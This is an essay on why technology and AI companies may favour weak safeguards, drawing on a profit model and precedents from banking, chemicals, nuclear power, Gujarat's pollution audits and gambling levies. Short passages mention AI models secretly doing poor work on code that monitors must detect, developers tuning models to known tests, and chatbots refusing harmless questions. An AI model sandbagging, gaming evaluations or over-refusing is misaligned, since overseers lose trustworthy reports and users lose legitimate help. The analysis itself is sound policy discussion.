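Suppose an online service has 10 million users who each spend 100 minutes a day on it, or about 6.1 billion hours a year. The company earns $0.06 from advertising for each hour of use, after running costs, or about $365 million a year. It can choose between two tools to reduce compulsive use. The strong tool would cut use by 15% and cost the company $54.75 million a year in lost income, while the weak one would cut use by 1.5% and cost about $5.5 million.

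Either tool brings in $10 million of goodwill, because parents, journalists and legislators can see that the company has done something but can't see how well the tool works. The tools also reduce what the company loses to lawsuits. Let L be its expected legal liability, the average amount it would pay in damages and settlements each year without a tool. The strong tool removes all of L, and the weak tool removes a tenth of it.

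In millions of dollars, the company gains 10 + L − 54.75 from the strong tool and 10 + 0.1L − 5.475 from the weak one.

| Expected liability (L) | Gain from strong tool | Gain from weak tool | The company prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | −$14.75 million | $7.5 million | Weak tool |
| $54.75 million | $10 million | $10 million | Neither over the other |
| $80 million | $35.25 million | $12.5 million | Strong tool |

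A firm does better financially with the strong tool than the weak one once its liability, L, exceeds $54.75 million. The strong tool costs $49.275 million more but removes an extra 0.9L of liability, so the two break even when 0.9L equals $49.275 million.

Both tools bring in the same amount of goodwill, so goodwill affects whether the company builds a tool but not which one it prefers. With L at $30 million and no goodwill, the weak tool would lose the company about $2.5 million a year, so the company would build neither. Goodwill that doesn't depend on results is therefore a good explanation of why companies launch weak tools.

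Now suppose outsiders measure both tools and publish the results, so that the weak one earns only $1 million of goodwill. The company would then switch to the strong tool at a lower value of L, $44.75 million. But if L is still $30 million, both tools now lose money, and the company would do best to withdraw the weak tool without replacing it. Publishing results can therefore expose a poor remedy without giving the company enough reason to build a better one.

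L can also be much smaller than the harm. Suppose users suffer harm worth $200 million a year. If the company pays for 15% of that, L is $30 million and it builds the weak tool. If it pays for 40%, L is $80 million and it builds the strong one. The initial harm is the same in both cases, but the share the company pays depends on how many users sue and how often they win. The $6 million verdict in the Los Angeles trial would hardly affect a company of Meta's size on its own, but a settlement of up to $18 billion could.

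The example assumes that a tool has to cut use a lot to prevent much harm, which isn't always true. A third tool might act only on the riskiest use, cutting total use by 1.5%, as the weak tool does, but removing 60% of the liability. The company would gain $22.5 million from it when L is $30 million and $52.5 million when L is $80 million, so it would prefer this tool to both of the others.

Crisis referrals may be a remedy that firms can offer without losing much engagement. Only about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so total use would barely change even if all of them closed the app and called a hotline. When a chatbot fails to offer a hotline, the reason is therefore more likely to be technical difficulty, low priority or the cost of reviewers than fear of lost engagement.

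### When heavy use costs the company money

The conflict can disappear if the company charges differently. Suppose the same service drops its adverts and charges everyone a flat $5 a month, while each hour of use costs it $0.02 in computing. The strong tool now saves the company $18.25 million a year, so the company would prefer it to the weak tool even if nobody ever sued.

That changes if the tool makes people cancel. If 3% of subscribers leave, the company loses $18 million a year in fees, almost all of what it saved. A company that charges a flat subscription has no reason to want someone to use the service for a third hour, but it still has a reason to want them to feel, at the end of each month, that they can't do without the service.

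Companies may also want more users even when they lose money on them, because a growing audience attracts investors and may bring in income later. A calculation that covers only one year leaves out these benefits.

### How chatbots earn money in late 2026

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products, and usage-based fees from software developers among the company's sources of revenue. A long conversation can therefore earn OpenAI money when a free user sees adverts, but cost it money when the user pays a flat subscription.

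OpenAI's advertising income has grown quickly since the company began selling adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October the company had more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). These rates scale recent income up to a full year, so the $3 billion partly reflects a busy shopping week.

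ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so advertising revenue of $2 billion a year is less than $2 per user, compared with $36.50 in the invented example. Many users see no adverts, so the figure for those who do is higher. For now, though, advertising gives OpenAI a weaker reason to prolong conversations than it gives the invented company. That reason will get stronger if this revenue keeps growing.

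Minutes of conversation also aren't equally valuable to OpenAI. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model works out what a user wants over several messages and advertisers then compete in an auction. Someone who spends ten minutes comparing laptops may be worth more to advertisers than someone who spends three hours talking about being lonely. If so, OpenAI could shorten the second conversation without losing much advertising income. It could publish how much it earns from very long sessions, which would help outsiders judge how strong the conflict is.

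The New York Times reported that OpenAI aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of 2025. OpenAI set this target about four months before the first adverts, so advertising income can't have been the immediate reason for it, although the company may already have been planning adverts. More daily users also means more possible subscribers. A ban on adverts in chatbots would therefore remove one reason to increase use and leave others in place.

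The case of teenagers suggests that incentives may not explain every failure. Teenagers' accounts carry no adverts, so a teenager who chats until midnight on a free account only costs OpenAI money that night. By this reasoning, OpenAI should want its break reminders for teenagers to work, but they rarely appeared in outside tests. The company may care more about keeping teenagers as future customers, or it may have designed the reminders badly.

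### Card fraud

Similar banks in different countries have faced different liability for the same harm. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, drew on a survey of cash machine fraud and found that the pattern of fraud depended on who had to pay for it. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible.

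British, Norwegian and Dutch banks became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

The spending puzzled Anderson for years, because one would expect the banks that bore the losses to spend more. He recalls in *Security Economics* that the economist Hal Varian suggested the answer was moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else will bear the loss. A bank that pays for fraud has a reason to find out which precautions work, while one that can blame the customer may spend heavily on the wrong ones and not notice. This is a good reason not to be impressed when a company cites the size of its safety budget, as Philip Morris did.

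This compares a few countries, and their banks may have differed in other ways. But the explanation fits the details well, including the odd result on spending.

The same rule would be harder to apply to chatbots. A disputed withdrawal has a date and an amount, and customers usually see it on their statements. When a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the family and the company may argue for years about whether the chatbot contributed. The nearest equivalent to the American rule might be a law that requires the company to prove, whenever a teenager with a linked account comes to serious harm, that its alert system worked. Such a law would settle who has to produce the records, but a court would still have to decide what caused the harm.

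Liability can also lead a company to focus on avoiding lawsuits instead of preventing harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research on insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims. These insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did less to improve the workplace. A chatbot company might respond to lawsuits with longer warnings and terms of service. It might also stop studying harm, since its own research can be shown to a jury, as Meta's survey of teenagers was.

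### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and worker safety that every member had to adopt.

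The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much and how, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

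In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The test was possible because American law required factories to report their releases of each of more than 200 toxic chemicals. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

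Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies, but that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The study is good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

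The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. A member could therefore have advertised a large, real reduction while doing worse than its competitors outside the programme. Likewise, an AI company that reports fewer harmful answers than last year could still be doing worse than its competitors.

Later research used more years of data and found worse results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, adjusting statistically for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

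Yet the programme seems to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method also found a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

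One possible reason the same companies became safer but not cleaner under the same codes is that they followed the codes more seriously where they would bear the loss themselves, much as the American banks did. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant, injure its workers and stop production, but routine emissions drift over the neighbours, who may never learn what they have breathed in. The two studies didn't test this explanation.

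The industry eventually made the programme stricter. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry responded to his study with Lenox by introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that early signs were encouraging. From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants before and after that change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

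One possible reason is that the original codes were about procedures. If certifiers checked only those, they could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing waste without checking whether it had reduced any. Similarly, an inspector who checked only that a chatbot company had a written policy on suicide alerts wouldn't know whether the company followed it.

Responsible Care did help its members in another way. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the programme began. King and Lenox had pointed out that the association was protecting a shared reputation, which it could do by changing what people thought of the industry instead of how much it polluted. In the worked example's terms, every member received the goodwill, regardless of how much it polluted.

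### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power companies also share a reputation, and they protected it by making one another safer. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects and grades its members' plants, and shares what it learns from one plant with the rest.

Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

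INPO mostly relies on peer pressure, but a member that ignores that pressure can lose money or its licence. The operators jointly own the mutual insurer that covers them. Trout explains that the insurer sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. This shared ownership gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants.

INPO could also turn to the regulator, as well as the insurer. Trout describes a case in which INPO leaked damaging information to the regulator and so brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives. King and Lenox mention two occasions when INPO chose to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, one of which ended in an order to shut down. The chemical industry's association had no such regulator to turn to.

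Safety also pays in this industry. An INPO executive told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, which lets a reactor sell more electricity. The strong tool in the worked example, by contrast, reduced the company's income.

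The evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its rules after 1979. Camacho reports that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since then, but serious accidents were rare before as well. Nieh isn't a neutral judge either, because he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer federal inspections. If the commission does reduce its oversight, INPO could lose some of the power that made it effective.

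INPO may also struggle to keep covering the whole industry. Membership is voluntary, and of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others say they may join later. Scott Morris, a former official at the commission, told Camacho that newcomers haven't yet seen the financial benefits and are more likely to regard INPO as red tape. An association of the largest AI companies could have similar trouble recruiting start-ups.

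### Rare disasters and AI

Competition can make a product safer without regulation. Trout argues that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to fix faults that customers often encounter, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because customers will switch to a rival whose product makes fewer mistakes. Companies have much less reason to prevent a disaster that may never happen, since customers can't tell which company is better protected against it.

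This distinction applies to the systems that monitor AI models. A company loses money when a model secretly does poor work on its code, so the company should want to detect that. It gains far less from detecting an extremely rare failure that would mostly hurt other people. The victims at Tumbler Ridge hadn't chosen ChatGPT over a safer competitor, and most possible victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't have chosen the AI that harmed them either.

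Lawsuits don't fully solve this problem, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. Trout puts the limit of what commercial insurers will cover at about $20 billion. If the company and its insurers could pay at most that much, its expected liability is only $20 million a year. In the worked example, a company with that expected liability would build the weak tool.

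Trout proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer like the one nuclear operators own. Each developer would then lose money if another was careless, and the insurer could set safety conditions for all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says his employer didn't fund the research.

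The nuclear precedent only partly supports Trout's argument. Operators had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before Three Mile Island, and it didn't prevent the accident. They created the mutual and INPO afterward. Insurers also have very little data on AI catastrophes, so they would have to guess at a fair price. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced coverage to win customers. A mutual would at least avoid the pressure to undercut rivals if every leading developer had to join.

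### How far does the tobacco comparison carry?

Critics of AI companies most often compare them to tobacco companies, and the comparison partly fits. Tobacco companies hoped to gain politically from programmes that didn't reduce smoking, and Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok first judged its time limit by its effect on public trust.

Critics of the tobacco companies could eventually quote thousands of internal documents about what executives wanted, but much less is public about the motives of AI executives, and what has come out is mixed. We therefore shouldn't assume that they design their safeguards for show. The case for measuring results doesn't depend on bad motives, because in the worked example even a company that sincerely wanted to protect its users would find the weak tool more profitable when L was $30 million.

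A bigger difference is that chatbots do people a lot of good. No amount of smoking is safe, so the only fully effective remedy is for people to stop buying cigarettes, and no cigarette company can want that. A chatbot company can prevent its most harmful conversations and still have a valuable business. So the belief that a firm can never want its own remedy to succeed is much less convincing for general assistants than for cigarettes.

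The comparison with tobacco companies is more convincing for some AI products than for others. If people use a companion chatbot mainly because they feel attached to it, a remedy for excessive attachment takes away what the company sells. The comparison is weaker for a company whose customers mostly want help with spreadsheets.

A good evaluation of a tobacco programme could concentrate on whether fewer people smoked. Because chatbots have benefits, researchers studying chatbot safeguards also need to measure what people lose when a safeguard blocks good uses. A shop that wrongly refuses to sell cigarettes to an adult causes a small inconvenience, but a chatbot that refuses harmless questions, or stops talking to a lonely person who has nobody else, may do real harm.

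AI companies can also redesign their products far more quickly than cigarette companies can. "Think. Don't Smoke" had been running for about four years when researchers published the first large survey of its effects. OpenAI decided to withdraw its flattering update two days after release. An AI company has less excuse for leaving a bad remedy in place, and can test a better one in weeks. But safeguards can get worse just as quickly, as when ChatGPT named hotlines less often after the launch of its teen mode. A single favourable evaluation is therefore worth less for a chatbot than for a cigarette, and researchers need to repeat their tests after important updates.

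Low-tar cigarettes measured low in tar on smoking machines but could give smokers as much tar as before. An AI developer could similarly train a model to give excellent answers to well-known test questions without improving how it handles a long conversation with a distressed person. This is easier when a product can be redesigned quickly, because the developer can adjust the model each time someone publishes a new test.

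AI companies control access to data that outside researchers need, an advantage the tobacco companies lacked. Researchers didn't need Philip Morris's permission to ask teenagers whether they smoked, look up television ratings or send a 15-year-old into a shop to try to buy cigarettes. Outsiders who study chatbots mostly have to rely on invented users, because the companies hold the real conversations.

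So we can't simply wait for independent researchers to catch a failing remedy, as they eventually did with tobacco. Even an honest company couldn't tell from its own records alone whether a remedy works, so somebody would have to combine those records with what families, schools and doctors know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends combining the industry's expertise with independent checks of its safety claims, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

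## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Who chooses and pays an evaluator can matter a lot. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who falsely reported 29% of their readings as within the legal limit. Researchers then tried assigning the auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and checking their work. False reports fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

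Industry funding doesn't always lead to favorable ratings, though. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from makers of the products it rates, but it gave ChatGPT its worst rating. Funders can also influence research without changing any results, by choosing which questions researchers study.

### How factories bought good reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered annual environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and send a report to both the factory and the state regulator.

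The court had tried to prevent abuse. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row.

These rules left the main reason to cheat in place. A factory that got a bad report could hire a different auditor the next year, so auditors won business by being known as lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator didn't trust the reports and seldom used them.

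### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
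3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions under both systems.

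Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor inventing a number might choose that range because the factory would pass without looking unusually clean.

| Audit system | Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
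|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, false reports of compliance fell from about 29 to about five in every 100 readings. The new system stopped most of the cheating but, as the 39% in the table suggests, not all of it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on factories under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

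The factories in the new system also cut their pollution, mostly water pollution. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other factories' (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The size of the effect is uncertain because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

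The dirtiest factories made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. Factories less than 50% over the limit faced those penalties less than 10% of the time. Honest reports reduced pollution where a factory had something to lose from them, as the history of card fraud and Responsible Care would suggest.

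### Which change made the difference?

We can't tell how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Testing the changes separately would have taken many more factories.

The changes also depended on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before. Even with checks, auditors chosen by the factories would have gained from a reputation for leniency. And a randomly assigned auditor on a very low fee would still have had to skip measurements.

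Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported at factories in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but didn't jump at other factories. However, the researchers introduced the bonuses everywhere in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

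The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the package as a whole, but only weak evidence for any one part of it, such as having somebody else pay the evaluator. The package cost an estimated $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. The experiment ran for only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and checkers might eventually have begun to collude.

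A similar system for chatbots would need a public body to assign the testers and a common fund to pay them. A second team could repeat some of the tests, but it would have to work fast in case the company updated the model. Random assignment might also be less practical when each tester needs months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

A harder problem is that evaluators of chatbots still disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, whereas Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant. Two honest teams could grade the same conversation differently, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that either had cheated.

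### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has changed how research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm are funded. Gambling companies used to have to give something each year to at least one organisation doing such work, but they decided how much, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy*. On 6 April 2025, a statutory levy replaced these contributions. The law requires gambling companies to pay the levy, and bodies outside the industry spend the money.

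Online gambling companies pay a levy of 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they keep after paying out winnings, while high-street betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%. An online company with a yield of £100 million owes £1.1 million, even if researchers funded by the levy have just published something damaging about it.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. Three public bodies lead the spending:

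| Purpose | Share | Approximate amount | Lead commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | £24 million | UK Research and Innovation |
| Prevention | 30% | £36 million | Office for Health Improvement and Disparities |
| Treatment | 50% | £60 million | NHS England |

The Scottish and Welsh governments also receive money for prevention and treatment, and a small part of the research money goes to the Gambling Commission.

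The charity GambleAware had commissioned much of this work under the old system, including the trial in which two companies' safer gambling videos backfired. It had campaigned for a statutory system since 2017. In July 2025 its trustees announced that it would close by 31 March 2026 because the new commissioners were taking over its work (GambleAware (2025)).

Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) summarises a letter Hargrave sent to MPs the day before the closure, criticising the transition. She wrote that the new commissioners had been slow to make decisions and that GambleAware had distributed £8.3 million in 2025–26 to keep the system stable. GambleAware had also closed a support app with more than 10,000 users, and Hargrave feared that important data would be lost.

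Hargrave also warned that services would fragment. Nobody was in overall charge of the new system, and there was no national strategy. NHS England had rejected a proposal for a single clinical reporting system. She wrote that staff could miss patients at high risk of suicide if regional and national services kept separate records.

GambleAware had an obvious reason to think well of the system it had run. Hargrave was writing before the new one had fully started, so her warnings about patients were predictions. But the change had already caused the delays and the closure of the app.

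The levy makes it harder for a gambling company to punish research it dislikes. It is too early to tell whether the research will be better, and the levy includes nothing like Gujarat's repeat measurements. Civil servants can also favor some research topics over others, especially where the government has already committed to a policy.

A levy on AI companies could cause the same handover problems. The Youth AI Safety Institute was able to compare ChatGPT before and after the launch of its teen mode only because the same team had run the same prompts in July. If a new public body replaced such a team too abruptly, there might be nobody left who had the earlier results or knew how to repeat the tests.

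### Who pays for the Youth AI Safety Institute?

The Youth AI Safety Institute launched in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million. It lists three funders connected to industry: Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its other funders include investors and charitable foundations such as the Walton Family Foundation. The institute doesn't say how much each funder gives.

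The institute says it alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. Its parent organisation, Common Sense Media (2026), says current employees and affiliates of funders can't sit on the institute's advisory board. Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's work on AI, addressed the conflict of interest in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), saying the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. He also said that companies whose products his organisation rates yell at it all the time.

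The institute issued its "unacceptable risk" rating in October and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen mode and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. Before the funding arrived, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT only "high risk". This is good evidence that OpenAI's connection to a funder didn't make the rating more lenient.

It is weaker evidence about other funders. Before the October rating, Common Sense Media had rated Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk", which may be what Claude deserved. An evaluator might also be too harsh in order to prove its independence when people question its funding. A team funded by neither company could repeat the same prompts on both chatbots, as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

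The institute is in a better position than Gujarat's old auditors, because OpenAI didn't hire it to rate ChatGPT and can't replace it with a more lenient firm. But its three industry funders can stop giving. If they supplied $2 million of the $20 million, the institute could lose all of it and continue much as before, but if they supplied $15 million, it would have to abandon most of its work. The institute could show how dependent it is on them by publishing the amount and length of each funder's commitment.

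Common Sense Media has another tie to OpenAI. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their competing California ballot proposals on children's AI safety into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media (2026)). Common Sense Media was campaigning alongside OpenAI in the same year that its institute tested OpenAI's product, though Reed told Hendrix that the institute itself won't take part in advocacy.

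### Honest answers to convenient questions

Gujarat's auditors biased their results by reporting false numbers. Bias can also enter earlier, when someone decides what to study. Suppose researchers could ask 20 questions about a chatbot, and honest studies would find good news on ten and bad news on ten. If the company pays for eight studies of the first kind and two of the second, 80% of its studies will report good news, even though every researcher is honest.

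*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies influence research partly by choosing whom to fund. A company can pay scientists who already favour methods or topics that suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps those scientists publish more and rise in their field, so the field changes even though no one has changed their mind. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar.

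The design of a study can also favour one answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance in a study of Facebook's benefits to wellbeing. Meta and outside academics used a stricter one to study possible harms around the 2020 American election. They found that people who left Facebook were somewhat less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but judged the result not significant after correcting for multiple tests, though it would have passed the lenient test. The correction was good practice, but studies of benefits should use the same standard.

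Companies can also limit what outside researchers can study by limiting the data they share. Meta has agreed to give four research teams data about teenagers on Instagram, through a non-profit called the Center for Open Science, but the teams can't ask for the specific posts the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams can't investigate that difference. Privacy is a good reason not to hand over a teenager's whole feed, but Meta could share the percentage of posts in each category, which it has evidently been able to calculate.

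### How common are industry ties?

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), measured these ties in 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers looked for authors who, in the previous three to five years (depending on the journal's disclosure rules), had been employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff.

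At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the articles, but readers could have found a link to industry in only 20%. Of the articles handled by an academic editor, 35% had an editor with recent ties, and none disclosed the editor's ties.

The researchers estimate that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That figure is less certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers had ties about as often as the 82 who agreed to be named. The definition of a tie is also broad enough to include an author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the article is about Twitter. But the public records they used missed most of the company funding that editors listed on their own CVs, so the 49% may be too low.

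The study offers some evidence of bias in the choice of research questions, though none of this shows that the articles' results were wrong. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. A company would naturally prefer the first topic, because the remedy is to change what users do, while the second might lead to changes in the product.

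But the researchers can't show that the money caused this pattern. Scientists who study how users share false headlines may find it easier to work with companies, or need their help more. Research on mental health, the topic most relevant to teenagers, had about the expected share of industry ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues would still allow cooperation with industry, since companies have data that nobody else can supply. They want journals to enforce disclosure, and editors to consider whether a company saw the results before it decided to take part.

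### Paying the groups that speak for children

When Meta launched Instagram's Teen Accounts in 2024, it quoted praise from the president of the National PTA, America's largest parent-teacher association, in its announcement. Meta didn't mention there that it sponsors the association, according to *Working the Refs*, an August 2025 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. Many of the safety tools in those accounts later failed outside tests.

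Meta also pays ConnectSafely, an American non-profit that writes parents' guides to Meta's products, and PROJECT ROCKIT, an Australian group that campaigns against bullying. In a 2024 television interview, PROJECT ROCKIT's chief executive, Lucy Thomas, criticised Australia's social media ban for under-16s without mentioning Meta's funding.

The groups deny that the money controls them. The National PTA says it doesn't endorse any platform and wants to take part wherever people make decisions about children. Thomas says every partnership includes a clause that protects her group's right to criticise, and that many academics share her view of the ban. Meta says the groups disclose its support on their websites, but a parent who reads only the announcement or watches only the interview won't see the disclosure.

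There is some evidence that the groups are independent. In January 2025 PROJECT ROCKIT and ConnectSafely joined other Meta advisers in raising concerns about the company's decision to end its fact-checking programme and moderate less content. Like the institute's rating of ChatGPT, this shows that a funded group can criticise its funder, but outsiders can't observe how often such groups stay silent.

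Meta's grants for Instagram research are a clearer example of how a funder can influence which questions get studied. Between 2018 and 2021, the company paid for studies of women entrepreneurs, fitness communities, astronauts' use of social media and safety messages for people taking selfies on cliffs. These are reasonable subjects, but parents can't learn much from them about whether Instagram harms teenagers. One grant went to a researcher studying wellbeing, who later co-wrote a paper that found no significant difference in anxiety, depression or loneliness between people who used Instagram and people who didn't. He told the Tech Transparency Project that Meta had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication. His statement addresses the concern about biased results, but Meta still chose which projects to fund.

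OpenAI has also paid for advocacy. It reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and several organisations that backed the campaign didn't know OpenAI was funding it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. OpenAI did disclose its role to the state in its *Statement of Members* (2026), a California filing signed on 8 January that names the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity is unlikely to search campaign finance records before backing a campaign. In March, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the proposal, which they said would limit families' ability to sue.

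### OpenAI's research grants

OpenAI also funds outside research on its products' effects. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health.

 OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications, which its own experts reviewed.

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, the developmental psychology and AI researchers Matias and Epps (2025) objected that OpenAI's grants were far too small. They ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research project grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was about $643,000. A small study will often be inconclusive, and a company can then say that scientists haven't found clear evidence of harm. Matias and Epps also complained that OpenAI was withholding the most useful resource, its records of how people use ChatGPT.

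OpenAI's next programme addressed the first objection. In September 2026 it offered $5 million for research on teenagers, with up to $1 million per project. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) invites studies of whether safeguards work, and says reviewers will consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. The programme doesn't offer researchers any of OpenAI's data.

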